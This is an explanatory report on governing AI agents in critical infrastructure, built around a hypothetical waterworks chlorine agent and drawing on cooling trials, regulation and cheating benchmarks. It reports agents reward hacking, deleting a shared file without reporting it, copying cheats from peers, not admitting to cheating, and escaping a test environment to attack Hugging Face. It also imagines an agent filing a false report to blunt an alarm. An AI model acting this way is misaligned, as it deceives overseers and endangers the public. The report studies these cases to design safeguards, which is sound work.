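The energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below after nine months. Google had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. But a comparison with past performance is fairly weak evidence, because the weather and the equipment also change.

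Some researchers doubt that this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source showing that Google used more than predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. The distinction hardly matters to an owner, because in either case the system acted on a rule that it had learned from data and that no engineer could read.

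### A controlled test in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial with a much better design. Researchers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that supplies building controls, put a similar controller in charge of the cooling plants at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

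For three months at each site, the learning controller and Trane's conventional rules alternated daily. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The learning controller used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the mixed building. Its advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment was running close to capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these were two experiments, not a broad rollout.

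The controller could choose up to 12 settings every five minutes, so it made 288 decisions a day, as many as the chlorine agent. The researchers set 59 limits on its actions, such as the lowest water temperature it could request, and software could guarantee that it never broke them. They set another 24 limits on sensor readings, such as the resulting temperature or flow, but nobody could guarantee these because they depended on how the plant responded. The controller discarded actions that it predicted were likely to break a limit, but it still broke some of the sensor limits, about as often as the conventional rules did.

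The waterworks has the same two kinds of limit. A field controller can guarantee that the setpoint stays between 0.6 and 1.5 mg/L, but it cannot guarantee enough chlorine at the most distant tap, because that depends on the weather, the pipes and how long the water stays in them. An approved range therefore controls what the agent requests much more firmly than what customers drink.

Writing the limits was harder than the researchers expected. Building managers could recognise a problem when they saw it, but they struggled to list every problem situation in advance. Some limits were so tight that the conventional rules broke them too, and the researchers had to revise those limits with Trane. Sometimes the limits on actions conflicted and left no permitted action. An owner who adds interlocks and range checks one at a time could create the same problem for an agent, and would need a default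 for when that happens.

The training data caused a subtler fault. The conventional rules had chosen many of the same settings throughout the historical record, so early models learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand and gave the settings little weight. Their predictions looked accurate but were of little use for choosing a setting. The researchers found the fault by slightly changing a setting in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. A water utility that has held chlorine at 1.0 mg/L for ten years should expect the same difficulty, because its archive contains almost no evidence of what happens at 0.7 mg/L.

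The researchers also retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far, so this controller had no settled version like the one at the Japanese plant. A clean record in September came from dozens of slightly different models. The training method, the limits and the building's own control system, which could alter an unsafe action or switch back to the conventional rules, stayed fairly constant. The trial is good evidence that a frequently changing controller can work inside fixed protections, but much weaker evidence for any particular day's model.

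### What companies had deployed by 2026

Learning controllers have since moved beyond single trials. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its controllers were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a process that uses a chemical called an amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* (Payne, 2025) describes a cautious three-phase introduction, in which the controllers again trained on a simulator and engineers assessed their reliability before connecting them to the plant. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant has since used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power.

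Yokogawa calls these controllers "AI agents", and they act on the process without asking an operator. But they use the same learning method as the controller at the Japanese plant, not a language model. Someone who read only the headlines could easily mistake Fadhili for proof that an agent like the one at the waterworks can run a gas plant.

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert M. Lee (2026), the head of Dragos, reports that early adopters among infrastructure owners are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are "exploring agentic AI" in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He names no owners and does not specify whether the agents only advise or also act. That difference matters more to a regulator than the number of projects, because levels A and C need very different protections.

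Lee adds that boards and investors are pressing for quick adoption, which shortens testing and weakens the scrutiny of new suppliers. The Japanese trial took 18 months, and the continuous run was only the last 35 days. An owner under pressure would be tempted to cut the 17 months before it.

Agents are probably capable enough to operate industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen found that AI models could work their way through unfamiliar industrial systems in a laboratory and move physical equipment. An owner also needs to know whether such an agent will follow the rules it is given.

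### Cheating rates and model updates

Researchers say an agent cheats when it gets a task marked as complete by a forbidden or unintended route, which is usually called reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents do this during ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

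Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

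The table shows seven of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the best models is uncertain. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

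Differences between one company's models matter most when a supplier updates an agent's model. If a supplier moved the chlorine agent from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon, the agent's cheating rate on this test would fall from 62.8% to 8.0%. If the supplier later switched to Gemini 4 Hydrogen, perhaps to save money, the rate would more than double. The inventory entry, server, account, instructions and permitted range might be the same for all three models, in which case an auditor who compared these records would see no change.

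Newer versions of a model do not always behave better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar study of cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese press report, gives the results for each model. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%) and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). The small rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance, but the results do not show the steady improvement that an owner might expect when installing an update. AISI used another AI model to detect cheating and regards its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

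AISI also found that models did not always admit to cheating when asked. An owner who has to explain a low chlorine level to a regulator within 24 hours should therefore rely on logs from the SCADA server and treat the agent's account as a lead to check.

### Cheating tests and plant safety

Gray Swan's 62.8% refers to whole tasks, so multiplying it by 288 setpoints a day to predict 181 bad ones would be wrong. The rate in a plant could be far lower, because a test for cheating has to include a shortcut the agent could take, and many chlorine decisions offer none. The rate could also be higher if the utility measured the agent's performance badly. For example, if staff judged the agent by a water sample taken at nine every morning, it could raise the chlorine at seven and lower it again at ten to save money, while keeping every setpoint within the approved range.

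A low cheating rate also does not show that an agent is competent. An agent might follow every rule and still set the chlorine too low because it misjudged how long water stays in the pipes during a heatwave. Engineers test conventional controllers, which never cheat, because their settings can be wrong.

The harm a cheating model can do also depends on the rest of the plant. A strict range check, an independent trip on the dosing pump and an operator who watches the samples may keep the harm small even if the model cheats often, but a model with permission to edit control logic could do great harm even if it rarely cheats. The tests can help the utility choose between models and decide whether an update deserves a closer look. The utility still has to test the agent, its limits and its fallback together, on the utility's own process, to judge whether the water is safe.

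### Instructions as a limit

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to tell it what not to do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested how well this works. It gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs, and audited every run for cheating.

Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of cases. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four models. Models also changed how they cheated, searching the web for answers less often and probing the test's infrastructure more.

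These results support enforcing limits in the field controller as well as in the instructions. They also strengthen the case for treating a reworded instruction as a change. A supervisor probably expects adding a stern warning to be harmless, and it helped with most of these models, but a utility cannot know how its own model will respond without testing it.

Agents still need instructions against behaviour that engineers cannot write an automatic check for. The field controller cannot detect whether the agent is timing its chlorine doses to get a good result on the morning sample, but the instructions can forbid it. The utility then has to look for the behaviour in its records, for example by including some samples taken at random times.

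### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also start to break rules without any change to its model or instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass was a trick that the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

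Agents built on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then placed them in teams with a shared record of each other's work, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Some of the checks Vaid added had limited effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated anyway. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no agent objected, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second warning.

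Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for agents that started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. This suggests that restarting an agent regularly and passing on only short notes would remove much of a bad influence, although notes in a plant might contain more information than notes about programming.

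At the waterworks, a pumping agent and a chlorine agent might share a log of recent actions. If the pumping agent found a way to make its energy figures look better and the result was logged as a success, the chlorine agent might copy the approach. Neither agent's weights, instructions or inventory entry would have changed, so a change management procedure would have nothing to review. The utility could reduce the risk by letting each agent read only the data it needs, and by labelling rejected actions and removing them from the shared log. It should keep a full copy of the log elsewhere for investigators.

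The study is limited because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Honest work also could not pass the test, whereas an honest chlorine agent can usually satisfy both its customers and its supervisor. Results again differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

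### Incidents on working systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity exercise escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the exercise's automatic scorer. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

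Neither an inventory nor change management would have stopped this, because the agents' behaviour did not depend on anyone changing a recorded setting. The relevant controls are those on network connections, such as the ones in NERC's standards and Singapore's Code. But OpenAI had intended a similar separation, so a written rule would have added little unless someone also tested whether the barrier worked. Traffic monitoring had a better chance, because there were 70,000 messages, and even one should trigger an alarm on a network where agents should never communicate.

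AISI had a milder incident in its own tests. A configuration error had made one task impossible, but the model kept trying. It eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alarm. This did no damage, and AISI strengthened its test environment afterwards. Impossible tasks are a realistic danger in a plant too. If a pump fails and the agent can no longer keep the reservoirs full, the utility wants it to stop and call an operator rather than look for another way to reach the goal.

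Incidents of agents misusing write access they were given appear to be more ordinary. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of public complaints from users, contains 3,607 reports, of which 622 concern destructive actions. The project rates 121 of its reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and about 79% as minor or negligible. The reports are unverified, an AI model sorted them, and people rarely post when nothing goes wrong. The collection shows what kinds of damage to plan for but not how likely they are.

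The file deletion in Gray Swan's test is a good example of such cases. The agent had permission to delete files. A separate identity for the agent would have shown that it deleted the file, and a backup would have made it possible to restore the file. Narrower permissions could have prevented the deletion if the storage system had let each team's agent delete only that team's files. Human approval before deletions, which CISA and its partners recommend for critical records, could also have prevented it if the reviewer had checked who was using the file.

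*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which the agent both overstepped its task and deceived the user in some way. In five cases, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Such monitoring is often enough in an office, but in a waterworks an agent could write 12 bad setpoints in the hour a monitor might take to notice one.

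### Applying the controller evidence to agents

The successful learning controllers depended heavily on protections outside the AI, which would also work for a language-model agent. An owner can reasonably cite the Google and Trane systems as evidence that this arrangement works when the equipment's limits are well understood and there is enough time to recover from a poor decision.

The controllers' performance is much harder to apply to language-model agents. The controllers took in numbers from sensors, such as 50 temperatures, flows and equipment states at the Trane sites. An intruder could falsify a reading but could not use it to change the controller's goal. A language-model agent may also read maintenance reports, messages and the work of other agents, and Vaid's experiments show how far such text can shift its behaviour. The controllers also chose from a fixed set of actions, while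 an agent with several tools can combine them in ways its owner never considered. Even the building managers, with 12 settings to consider, could not list every bad outcome in advance.

The records also differ in length. A controller that keeps the same model for a year can build up a year of evidence. If a supplier replaces an agent's model every month, each version has at most about 30 days of service. By the same arithmetic as for the Japanese plant, 30 days without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly one day in ten. Results from older versions are still some evidence, but models from the same company differed enough in Gray Swan's test that an owner can assume little about a new version from them.

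A utility that wants both kinds of AI could divide the work between them. A fixed version of a conventional or learning controller could adjust the chlorine, since the evidence for narrow controllers is strongest for this kind of task. The language-model agent could identify from maintenance reports and customer complaints that a pipe closure will leave water standing in one district, and propose a higher chlorine setpoint to the operator.

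## Approving a range of changes in advance

If a supplier releases a new model every month, a water utility has to review twelve models a year or accept some without review. Regulators of medical devices and of AI have an approach that might solve this problem. A reviewer assesses the planned changes once, before the product enters service, and later changes that match the plan need no new approval.

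For the chlorine agent at level C, advance approval would have to cover both the setpoints the agent writes every five minutes and the updates to the model that chooses them. The two need different evidence, because an engineer can judge today whether 0.7 mg/L is an acceptable chlorine level, but nobody can yet examine a model the supplier will release next March.

### The FDA's change control plans

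The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise significant changes to a medical device one at a time. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that changes the manufacturer describes beforehand in a predetermined change control plan don't need separate authorisation. Ropes & Gray (2024) consider such plans particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve.

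The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August of that year. It covers all AI-enabled device software. As Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out, the earlier draft was limited to machine learning. The FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them
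- an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that uses ultrasound images to estimate how well a heart pumps, and it plans to retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner. Under its protocol, the company could reserve 1,000 scans for testing and release the new version only if it is at least as accurate as the old one on every brand. In the impact assessment, the company would consider whether improving results on the new scanners could make the software less accurate for some group of patients.

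The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The company can then make each listed change without another submission, provided it follows the protocol. In February 2020, for example, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. Specialists can judge whether an image is good enough for a diagnosis, so the manufacturer has a fairly clear test for each new version.

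A change outside the plan may still need a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether it does (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Planned changes should normally stay within the device's intended use, so the ultrasound company could not use its plan to start diagnosing tumours. A promise to "improve the model" would be too vague, because nobody could test whether an update matched it.

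The medical model is attractive for infrastructure because an outside reviewer sees the limits and the tests before anyone relies on them. It is harder to apply where the right answer is unknown. The ultrasound company can check its software against specialists' measurements, but a waterworks has no similar reference for the correct chlorine setpoint on a given day.

### When AI in a waterworks is high-risk

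The EU AI Act applies directly to AI in infrastructure, alongside NIS2. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems and cover risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. AI is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. For the chlorine agent, this would usually be the supplier.

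EU lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component in 2026. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure may endanger them. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, adds that systems intended solely for purposes such as efficiency or automation have no safety function.

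The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not binding, are narrower still. To count as high-risk under the draft, the AI must directly protect the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous fault or triggering a safe stop. A member state must also have designated the infrastructure's owner as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. Two neighbouring utilities could therefore run identical agents, with only one classed as high-risk.

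It is debatable whether the chlorine agent is a safety component. The supplier could argue that it sells an optimisation tool and that under-treated water does not damage pipes. The draft also allows for backup systems that would prevent the harm, so a good backup might take the agent out of the high-risk class. A trip on the dosing pump would not help the supplier, because it does not prevent under-dosing.

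The better reading is that the agent is a safety component. It saves electricity, but its instructions also require it to keep enough chlorine in the water, so efficiency is not its sole purpose. Its failure could make people ill, which satisfies the second half of the legal definition whether or not the pipes are damaged. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. The guidelines for AI in products also support this reading. Under them, according to Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines*, AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently can be a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

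Moving the agent from level C to level B would not necessarily change its class. Slaughter and May explain that classification depends on the intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. However, the Commission's examples for the power grid are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about grid stability, but not if it does so for an operator to check. A supplier of a level A or B agent could probably find an example to support either classification.

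The Commission treats linked systems as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the work between several agents would not avoid the rules.

### Substantial modification

The provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the system legally counts as new and needs another assessment. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

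Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent whose memory grows arguably does this, so a supplier could specify in advance what the agent may remember and how far its memory may influence the setpoint.

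A monthly model update fits Article 43(4) less well, because the supplier replaces the model instead of letting it learn. The supplier would have to rely on the general definition, which excludes changes it foresaw or planned. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, treats a supplier's replacement of the underlying model as an unsettled case. The replacement could be substantial if the initial assessment did not anticipate it.

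A supplier planning monthly updates would have to set measurable limits and tests for them, much as the FDA recommends. Announcing the updates should not be enough. CERRE notes that planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and a supplier cannot assess the risks of unspecified changes. CERRE also lists changes outside the model that may affect a system's risks, including new tools and changes to instructions, safety thresholds or human oversight. A supplier could therefore make a substantial modification without changing the model, for example by giving the agent permission to stop the pumps.

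The utility becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk agent or gives a general-purpose AI assistant from the office a high-risk job such as chlorine dosing. CERRE considers the second rule poorly suited to agents, because an agent might take up a high-risk activity that nobody assigned to it.

Even a well-planned update can cause problems in another system. In a hypothetical example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The supplier recalibrates the scoring system under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate. But the other systems were set up for the old scores, so they may perform worse even though nobody changed them. The same could happen at the waterworks if a new demand forecast made the chlorine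 agent estimate that the water was fresher. The utility should therefore test an update together with every system that uses its output.

### Who checks, and from when

Under Article 43(2), the provider of infrastructure AI in this high-risk category carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outside assessor is required. The main exception is AI built into a product, such as certain machinery, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment. The authorities do not approve a system in advance, though they can examine it later.

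The supplier of a waterworks agent decides for itself whether its planned changes are narrow enough, whereas an FDA reviewer can reject a medical device plan as too vague. CERRE describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers, because a broad one reduces the need for later reassessment. A utility that wants an independent opinion should require one in the purchase contract.

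Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, guard against trusting it automatically, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

None of this requires an operator to approve every setpoint, so the article is compatible with level C, but it does affect how the utility designs the stop function. Freezing the last setpoint at 0.6 mg/L would stop the agent but might not be safe, whereas returning to 1.0 mg/L would be safe. The operator also cannot reverse a dose once the water has left the plant, so an effective overseer needs an alarm that sounds early enough to act on.

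The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They moved the start of the high-risk rules for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

Systems in use before a cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but two law firms that wrote before the final amendments gave different dates. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) used the new starting date of 2 December 2027, while Slaughter and May warned that the cut-off remained 2 August 2026. A utility that installs an agent in early 2027 should take legal advice before relying on the exemption. The exemption might not last long anyway, since a new model could be a significant design change. Public authorities that use older high-risk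 systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which matters for publicly run waterworks.

### A sample plan for the chlorine agent

The plan below combines an approved range for the agent's setpoints with an FDA-style procedure for model updates. The numbers are illustrative, and a real utility would have to derive its own from its water, pipes and legal limits.

| Part of the plan | Content |
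|---|---|
| Permitted setpoints | Chlorine between 0.6 and 1.5 mg/L, with a change of at most 0.1 mg/L in any 60 minutes |
| Independent limits | The field controller rejects any other setpoint from the agent. A separate trip stops the dosing pump if chlorine reaches 2.0 mg/L. The agent has no access to the programming of either. |
| Permitted updates | New versions of the same supplier's model, with the same instructions, tools and permissions |
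| Tests before an update | A rerun of the past year's readings, including the hottest week; 200 documents containing planted instructions, none of which the model may follow; then 14 days of proposals while the old version stays in charge |
| Impact assessment | Effects on the most distant taps, on the pumps, and on the operators' ability to run the plant without the agent |
| Return to conventional control | The setpoint returns to 1.0 mg/L immediately if an independent analyser at the far end of the network reads below 0.4 mg/L for 30 minutes, if no valid setpoint arrives for 15 minutes, if the controller rejects three setpoints in a day, or if an operator orders it |
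| Changes that need fresh approval | A wider range, a new tool, a reworded goal, or any edit to control logic |

The hourly limit has to be worded so that the controller compares each new setpoint with every setpoint from the past hour. If the controller checked only the previous setpoint, the agent could change the value by 0.1 mg/L every five minutes, or 1.2 mg/L an hour, which is more than the whole range. With the full comparison, crossing the range from 0.6 to 1.5 mg/L takes about nine hours. The limit should not apply to operators or to the fallback, because contamination may require much more chlorine immediately.

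The update tests are useful but far from conclusive. Even if the model ignores all 200 planted instructions, it could plausibly still follow about 1.5% of similar ones, by the same arithmetic as for the Japanese chemical plant. An attacker would also look for instructions unlike those in the test. The 14-day trial would produce 4,032 proposals, but a trial in March would not show how the model performs in August, so the plan also requires a rerun of the past year.

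If the supplier released a model every month, each version would spend about half its month in these tests, so the utility would probably do better to adopt only two or three a year. For an urgent security fix, the utility could let the conventional controller take over during the tests.

The plan also needs approval from someone other than the agent's supplier. The utility's engineers know the pipes better than the supplier does, and an outside engineer would have less to gain from approving the plan than either of them.

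### Limits without predictions

A plan like this suits changes that engineers can list and measure. A chlorine setpoint is a single number, and staff can sample the water to see its effect. Updates to a learning controller are also good candidates if they don't change which sensors the controller reads or which setting it adjusts.

A language-model agent is harder to approve in advance because it can choose a permitted setpoint for reasons nobody reviewed. It might choose 0.7 mg/L because the water is cold, as the engineers expected, or because a contractor's report mentioned that customers dislike the taste of chlorine. The setpoint may be harmless that day, but in the second case an outsider has influenced how the plant runs, and the agent might respond to a similar remark during a heatwave.

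A defender of the plan can reply that it doesn't matter how the agent chooses a value if engineers have ensured that every value it can set is safe. The field controller rejects 1.6 mg/L regardless of the reasoning behind it. Similarly, the limits on actions in the Google and Trane trials held even though the model changed every day.

This reply is convincing for any harm that requires a forbidden value. It fails when the agent can do harm with permitted ones.

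The simplest example is the agent that keeps chlorine at 0.6 mg/L all summer. The independent analyser in the sample plan would detect this only if it were installed in a part of the network where chlorine ran low.

Combinations of changes are harder to approve in advance. Suppose the agent also controls the pumps and switches some of them off overnight to save electricity. The water then stands in the pipes for longer and loses more chlorine. If the setpoint is low that night, the most distant taps may have too little protection, even though the pumping schedule and the setpoint are both within their approved ranges. A joint limit could require at least 0.9 mg/L whenever water stands for more than six hours. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Twelve settings, the number in one of the cooling trials, give 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, before accounting for timing.

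The reply is weakest when an agent's actions are not numbers. An agent might, for example, also be allowed to file maintenance requests. If the independent analyser keeps returning the plant to conventional control, the agent could falsely report that the analyser reads too low and ask for a recalibration. A technician who trusts the report would adjust the instrument, and the plan's most important alarm would then sound too late. The agent would have sent only permitted setpoints and filed a permitted request, and a range check cannot detect a false statement in that request. The analyser is independent of the agent's account, but the agent can still affect it through people who believe its reports.

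An owner can avoid much of this by giving the agent fewer ways to act. If the agent can send only one number to one controller, strange reasoning can cause harm only through that number. Requests to staff, pump schedules and anything else outside the numerical limits can go to an operator for approval, as at level B. The plan then covers much less than the agent could do, but engineers can check what it covers.

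The limits also determine how much the update tests matter. If every permitted sequence of setpoints is safe in all conditions, a poor new model will waste electricity or chlorine but won't make anyone ill. If some sequences are dangerous, public safety depends on the tests revealing that a model tends to choose them. The utility should therefore tighten the limits before it spends money on longer tests.

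None of the main infrastructure codes in Singapore, North America, the EU, the UK or Australia has a procedure for a regulator to approve such a plan for an AI agent. NERC's next change management standard comes closest because it lets an owner authorise a system to automate changes, but the standard concerns changes that affect security controls. In Singapore, an owner could attach the plan to its authorisation of the agent's range, although a waiver alone would not approve future models. Under the more flexible European, British and Australian codes, an owner could use the plan as evidence of careful risk management, but an auditor might not accept its limits.

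## Proposed additions: agent controls, guidance and binding rules

Approving a range of changes in advance works only if the owner has a record of what may change, and most codes don't provide for recording an agent's instructions, tools or memory. Officials and industry groups in the United States and Singapore have proposed additions to fill some of these gaps. Nearly all of these additions are voluntary. The one binding rule would apply only to US federal agencies, and its main requirements are not specific to AI.

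### How a control overlay works

NIST maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Each control has an identifier, a requirement and a discussion that explains it. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and many other organisations choose to. The catalogue has to suit systems as different as payroll and a laboratory, so NIST also publishes standard sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Each organisation starts with one of these sets and tailors it.

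An overlay lets specialists do that tailoring once for a whole class of systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, control enhancements and supplementary guidance that results from tailoring. An overlay can change a requirement, set a value the requirement leaves open (such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities), or explain how an existing requirement applies to unfamiliar equipment.

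NIST proposed its AI overlays in August 2025. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the series will cover assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments to write that in place of "artificial intelligence", so NIST's "SI agents" are ordinary AI agents.

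### From the original controls to the AI version

In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. One of its two example uses is a model that reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and automatically orders maintenance. A water utility could use such a model for its pumps. The table shows how three configuration controls from the catalogue appear in the outline. The last column is interpretation.

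| Control | Original requirement | What the outline adds | Still missing for the chlorine agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-08: inventory | List the system's components in enough detail to track them | Nothing so far | Whether the model, instructions, tools and memory are separate components |
| CM-02: baseline | Keep a current record of the approved configuration | Models, machine learning software, data sources and model settings | Instructions, tools and memory |
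| CM-04: impact analysis | Analyse a change's effect on security and privacy before making it | Effects on the model's behaviour, including those of changes to its data | Effects on what the agent does with its tools |

The inventory control has no AI version yet. NIST assumes that an organisation already applies the standard moderate-impact set of controls, which includes an inventory, and describes its list of AI controls as incomplete. For now, the utility decides whether a model counts as a separate component or as part of a server.

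The baseline control is more helpful. NIST leaves its requirement unchanged but adds a discussion that brings "AI components and dynamic models" into its scope. A utility that followed the control would have to record a replacement model, which Singapore's inventory rule and NERC's five-item list might not require. The outline does not mention tools or a growing memory, presumably because a model that predicts pump failures has neither.

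NIST's reason for the addition to impact analysis is that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". The analysis now extends to the data pipeline, the equipment and software that supply the model with data. Suppose a technician replaces a flow meter that reports in cubic metres per hour with one that reports in litres per second. The same flow would drop from 360 to 100 in the model's input, and the model might treat this as a sharp fall in the town's water use. Under the adapted control, an engineer has to work out how the model will respond to the new meter's readings, as well as check whether the meter opens a way into the network.

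A separate control, CM-03, covers who authorises changes, but NIST has so far listed it only as a candidate for the overlay. The outline therefore helps an engineer judge a model update but does not yet cover who should approve it.

### Why agents need their own overlay

Several other draft controls would suit the chlorine agent almost as they stand. NIST's advice on least privilege includes AI agents among the "non-human identities" that should have only the access they need, and suggests that each system have its own identity. Under another control, NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that fails their quality metrics. The utility could base a metric on last August's readings and reject any model that would have let chlorine fall too low on even one day that month.

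Singapore's Code leaves open whether a model update should trigger new security tests. NIST's outline partly answers this by recommending vulnerability scans after "significant AI model or pipeline changes", although the organisation still has to decide which changes are significant.

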